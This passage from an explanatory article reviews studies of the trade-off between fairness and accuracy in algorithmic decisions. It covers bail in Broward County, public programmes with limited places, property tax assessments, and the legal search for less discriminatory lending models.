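The result of their second constraint, equalized odds, depends much less on biased labels. By the article's counts, the constrained model made 300 mistakes about new arrests, compared with 292 for the unconstrained version, so accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Among people with no new arrest, the gap between Black people and others in the share labelled high risk fell from 17 points to 5. Among people with a new arrest, the gap in the share labelled low risk fell from 26 points to 21. The constrained model was also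 more lenient. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who had a new arrest, and these changes nearly cancel out in the overall accuracy. The counts need some caution because both unconstrained models predict arrests better than the commercial score they learned to reproduce (74% and 77%, compared with 66%), and the article does not explain why.

The article reports a similar pattern for mortgages, from an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and a colleague. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 points to 1.5 and raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while accuracy fell by about 3 points. Label bias is more plausible here because the labels were the lenders' own past decisions, the same decisions suspected of bias. But nobody knows whether the additional borrowers would have repaid, so the study cannot show whether the constraint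 corrected the lenders' mistakes or added new ones.

The argument applies less to Adult and Bank. Adult's label is reported income, and women's recorded incomes were lower because they earned less. Their pay may well have been unfair, but a model that predicts a high income for a woman who does not have one is still wrong about her income. A developer could object that income is a poor measure of what she deserves or could repay, but that would be a reason to choose another label. Bank's label is whether the client took the deposit, which is exactly what the bank wants to know. However, the dataset has selection bias because it covers only people the bank phoned, and most of the models in Wick and colleagues' simulations failed to handle that kind of bias.

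## Evidence from real decisions

Accuracy on COMPAS does not measure how many more violent crimes or needless detentions a fairness constraint would cause. Three studies come closer to measuring such consequences. One estimates crimes by released defendants and found a large trade-off. Another counts the people in need whom a public programme reaches and found a negligible trade-off. The third looks at property tax bills and found that accuracy and fairness improved together.

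### Bail in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, begin by putting a value on a detention rule. Let d be 1 if the rule detains a defendant and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. The rule's immediate utility is

E[y·d] − c·E[d]

The first term is proportional to the number of violent crimes prevented. The second is proportional to the number of people detained, and c is the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime. Detaining a defendant whose probability of violent crime is p adds p − c on average. The best rule without a fairness constraint therefore detains everyone whose p is at least c, regardless of race.

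The formula treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that detaining the sole carer of young children, for instance, may do more harm than detaining someone else. The formula also leaves out long-term effects.

They applied this to 3,377 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, estimating each person's risk with a logistic regression that excluded race. The label was an arrest for a violent crime within two years, which they consider less affected by biased policing than arrests for minor offences. They fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, which they prove is equivalent to choosing c. They then compared the best unconstrained rule with the best rule under each of three constraints, averaging over 100 random splits.

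| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here describes people whom the unconstrained rule would release. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of someone with a higher risk. The unconstrained rule also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

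The 9% is a relative increase, and it looks smaller on other scales. Suppose 700 of 1,000 defendants are released, and 10% of those released would commit a violent crime. A 9% increase is then about six more crimes. Among the 300 detainees, about six more would be people who would not have committed a violent crime. The rule would therefore make about 12 more mistakes, and accuracy would fall by just over one percentage point. That is within the range of losses Zafar and colleagues found on COMPAS, and many readers would call it small.

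Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not say which rule a county should choose, but they suggest ways to reduce the harm without separate thresholds for each race. US courts would probably examine such thresholds under their strictest standard. Instead, a county could raise the threshold for everyone, collect better data, or supervise risky defendants in the community rather than jail them.

### Programmes with limited places

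*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studies programmes that offer help but cannot reach everyone who needs it. The researchers developed the first three models below with government agencies. The fourth is for a hypothetical programme based on public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

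| Programme | Outcome predicted | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to grade |
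| Help for teachers' fundraising appeals | Appeal not fully funded | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

The measure of accuracy was precision among the people or properties selected, such as the share of the 500 people selected in Kansas who went back to jail. The fairness metric, a version of equal opportunity, was the ratio between groups' true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the chance that a person in need gets a place. All the unadjusted models had substantial disparities. In Kansas the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people, and among students the disparity was as large as 250%.

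To correct this, Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group. They trained models on data from one period and used the next period to work out how many places each group needed for the true positive rates to match. They then tested those numbers on a third, later period, as an agency would have to.

The thresholds greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. None of the changes was statistically significant, but with only five to ten test periods per programme, a significance test could easily miss a small loss, so the size of the changes is better evidence than their significance. In El Salvador, one percentage point of precision is 100 of the 10,000 students.

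The Kansas data also showed a weakness in constrained training. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model under Zafar and colleagues' constraint on false negative rates and selected the 500 people with the highest scores. The disparity was no smaller than with an unconstrained model. The constraint applies to decisions at the model's decision boundary, but the cut-off for a list of 500 depends on the number of places. An agency with limited places would therefore do better to adjust the list itself.

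### Property taxes

US counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, so the owner of an over-assessed home pays too much. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023, in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They measured accuracy by the percentage difference between a home's assessed value and its sale price. They measured unfairness by regressivity, the degree to which owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax.

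One measure of regressivity is the price-related differential. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. The ratios of assessment to price are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1.0. The ratio of total assessments to total prices is 0.87. The differential is 1.0 / 0.87, or 1.15, and a value above 1.03 counts as regressive.

By another measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones. Two experiments tested whether better models would improve both:

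- In 2,059 counties, Smith and colleagues compared a linear model that used three features of each property with one that used every feature available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.
- In 1,619 counties in states without caps on assessment increases, they added Census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race, to a model based on the existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties and improved together in 229.

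The near-perfect agreement applies only to counties with significant changes. More than half of the counties in the first experiment and 85% of those in the second had no significant changes to compare.

Accuracy and fairness improve together because an assessor with little information tends to guess close to the local average, which over-assesses cheap homes and under-assesses expensive ones. The measure behind the 98% figure shows how close the connection is. It is the slope of a line relating log(assessment / price) to log(price), and a negative slope is regressive. If a model makes the best possible prediction of log price from its features, the covariance between its predictions and the prices equals the variance of its predictions. The slope then simplifies to

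−(mean squared error of log price) / (variance of log price)

For such a model, a feature that reduces the error must also reduce regressivity. Real models only approximate the best prediction, so this did not guarantee the result in 907 of 908 counties, but it makes that result much less surprising.

Fairness and accuracy can still conflict. Owners of expensive homes in Cook County, Illinois, appeal their assessments about four times as often as owners of cheap ones. Successful appeals correct real errors, so they can make assessments more accurate overall but also more regressive. The county adopted a tree-based model in 2019, and an evaluation that Smith and colleagues cite found that the county had since cut tax obligations by over $1 billion for owners of the cheapest 70% of homes.

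### Why the results differ

| | Bail | Public programmes | Property taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of accuracy | Violent crimes prevented | Share of those selected who were in need | Error in assessed value |
| Fairness metric | Detention rates or false positive rates | True positive rates | Tax rates on cheap and expensive homes |
| Capacity | Fixed at 30% of defendants | Fixed at 500 to 10,000 places | No selection |
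| Change tested | Thresholds by race | Thresholds by group | More data |

The bail study and the public programmes both fixed the number selected, so fixed capacity alone cannot explain the contrast. The share selected may matter more. The programmes had places for about 3% of students and 11% of properties. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that with a short list, people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to be in need as people just above it, so swapping a few of them loses little precision. But they found no loss of precision at any list length they tried in Kansas, so the effect of the share selected remains a conjecture.

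Much of the apparent difference between the two studies comes from the choice of scale. In the example of 1,000 defendants, six fewer correct detentions out of 300 lowers precision by two points, compared with less than one point in the public programmes. The scale used for bail is the relative increase in cases missed. About 75,000 of the 300,000 students in El Salvador's data would leave school in a year, and the list would include roughly 5,000 of them. Missing 100 more would raise the number missed from 70,000 to 70,100, an increase of about 0.1%, compared with 9% for bail. The loss is smaller in El Salvador on both scales, but the difference looks enormous only on the second.

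The property tax study differs more fundamentally because its fairness metric measures a pattern of errors. Perfect accuracy would therefore satisfy that metric, although it would still violate demographic parity on Adult. The study's comparison also makes it easier to find gains in both accuracy and fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared the best constrained rule with the best unconstrained one, while Smith and colleagues compared weak models with models that had better information. They acknowledge that a county already using the best available model could still face a trade-off.

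### Less discriminatory alternatives

Whether a better model is available also matters in US law. A lender that justifies a disparity as necessary for its business can still lose a disparate-impact case if the plaintiff shows a less discriminatory alternative, which is a policy that serves the lender's goals equally well with less disparity. For an algorithm, this means a fairer model that is equally accurate, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

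Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this idea to challenge the Broward County estimate, citing research that many equally accurate models almost always exist for the same task. The argument applies more to real models than to that estimate. If a court knew every defendant's risk, only one rule would have the highest utility, and any fairer rule would have lower utility. A model that estimates risk imperfectly can have many equally accurate alternatives, some of them fairer.

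Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, looked for fairer models by retraining logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on random samples of Adult, newer census data and mortgage records. For each dataset and type of model, the gap in selection rates between groups often differed by about 20 percentage points between the fairest and least fair models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. A lender could therefore often choose a much fairer model with little loss of accuracy. However, each model was trained on part of a sample of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, which should make retrained models more alike.

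The paper's main contribution is a rule for when to stop searching for a fairer model. After training each model, the lender calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will be fairer than any so far, and multiplies it by the most the gap could still shrink. For example, if the smallest gap so far is 5 points and the chance is at most 2%, another model would reduce the gap by at most 0.1 points on average. The lender can stop when that reduction is worth less than the cost of training another model. In the experiments, the true expected reduction had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models.

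A court also needs to know whether a proposed alternative would work on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that past data alone cannot establish this. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid and every applicant since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity among the later applicants, but would be useless to a lender. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness, which would favour simple models over ones that memorise past cases. They also prove that finding a fairer model is computationally intractable in the worst case, but in experiments they sometimes found one with no loss of performance on new data.

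Finding an alternative is harder for an outsider. As *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes, the straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data, and a rejected applicant usually has neither.

The legal pressure on lenders to search has also weakened. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's reading of the underlying statute. Black, Bogen and colleagues, in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), write that courts have consistently read the statute as prohibiting disparate impact.

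### Outcomes that past decisions hide

The cost of a fairness constraint is especially hard to estimate in lending, because the constraint changes decisions about refused applicants, whose repayment outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender approved 600 of 1,000 past applicants, and a constrained model would also approve 50 of the 400 it refused. The constraint might be profitable if 48 of those 50 would repay and cause large losses if only 25 would, but the lender cannot tell from its records how many would.

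The Broward County estimate has the same problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept only people who had spent two years out of custody or were arrested for a violent crime within two years. This is probably a large part of why their sample has about 1,900 fewer people than the one Zafar and colleagues used. Judges may have detained people who were more dangerous than their records suggest. If so, releasing them would cause more crime than the model predicts, and the 9% could be too low. But the sample also includes people arrested for a violent crime however briefly they were free, and leaves out some who were free for less than two years and had no such arrest. This inflates the rate of violent crime, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

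Missing outcomes are less of a problem for property taxes, since the owner decides whether to sell. Homes that sell may still differ from those that do not. When Smith and colleagues reweighted the sales in ten counties to correct for this, all but one of the estimated changes kept the same direction. Discrimination by buyers may also push sale prices in majority-Black neighbourhoods below what the homes are worth, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

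### Few deployed systems are open to study

The formula behind the commercial COMPAS score is a trade secret, and most assessors do not publish their methods. Rodolfa and colleagues used four datasets, but only the one for the hypothetical programme is public. Lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but Black and colleagues describe their study, based on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, as the first empirical account of how lenders do this. Every regulated lender they heard from had a fair-lending team, and many looked most closely at models used to decide who gets credit and at what price. Lenders searched for fairer models in widely different ways. The interviews do not show how much accuracy the lenders gave up.

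Even an open model would show only part of a decision's effects, because officials can ignore its advice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a trial in Virginia that randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average. In Kentucky, missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose after the state made risk assessment mandatory, according to research cited by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. Neither evaluation compared a fairness-constrained tool with an unconstrained one, which would measure the trade-off directly.
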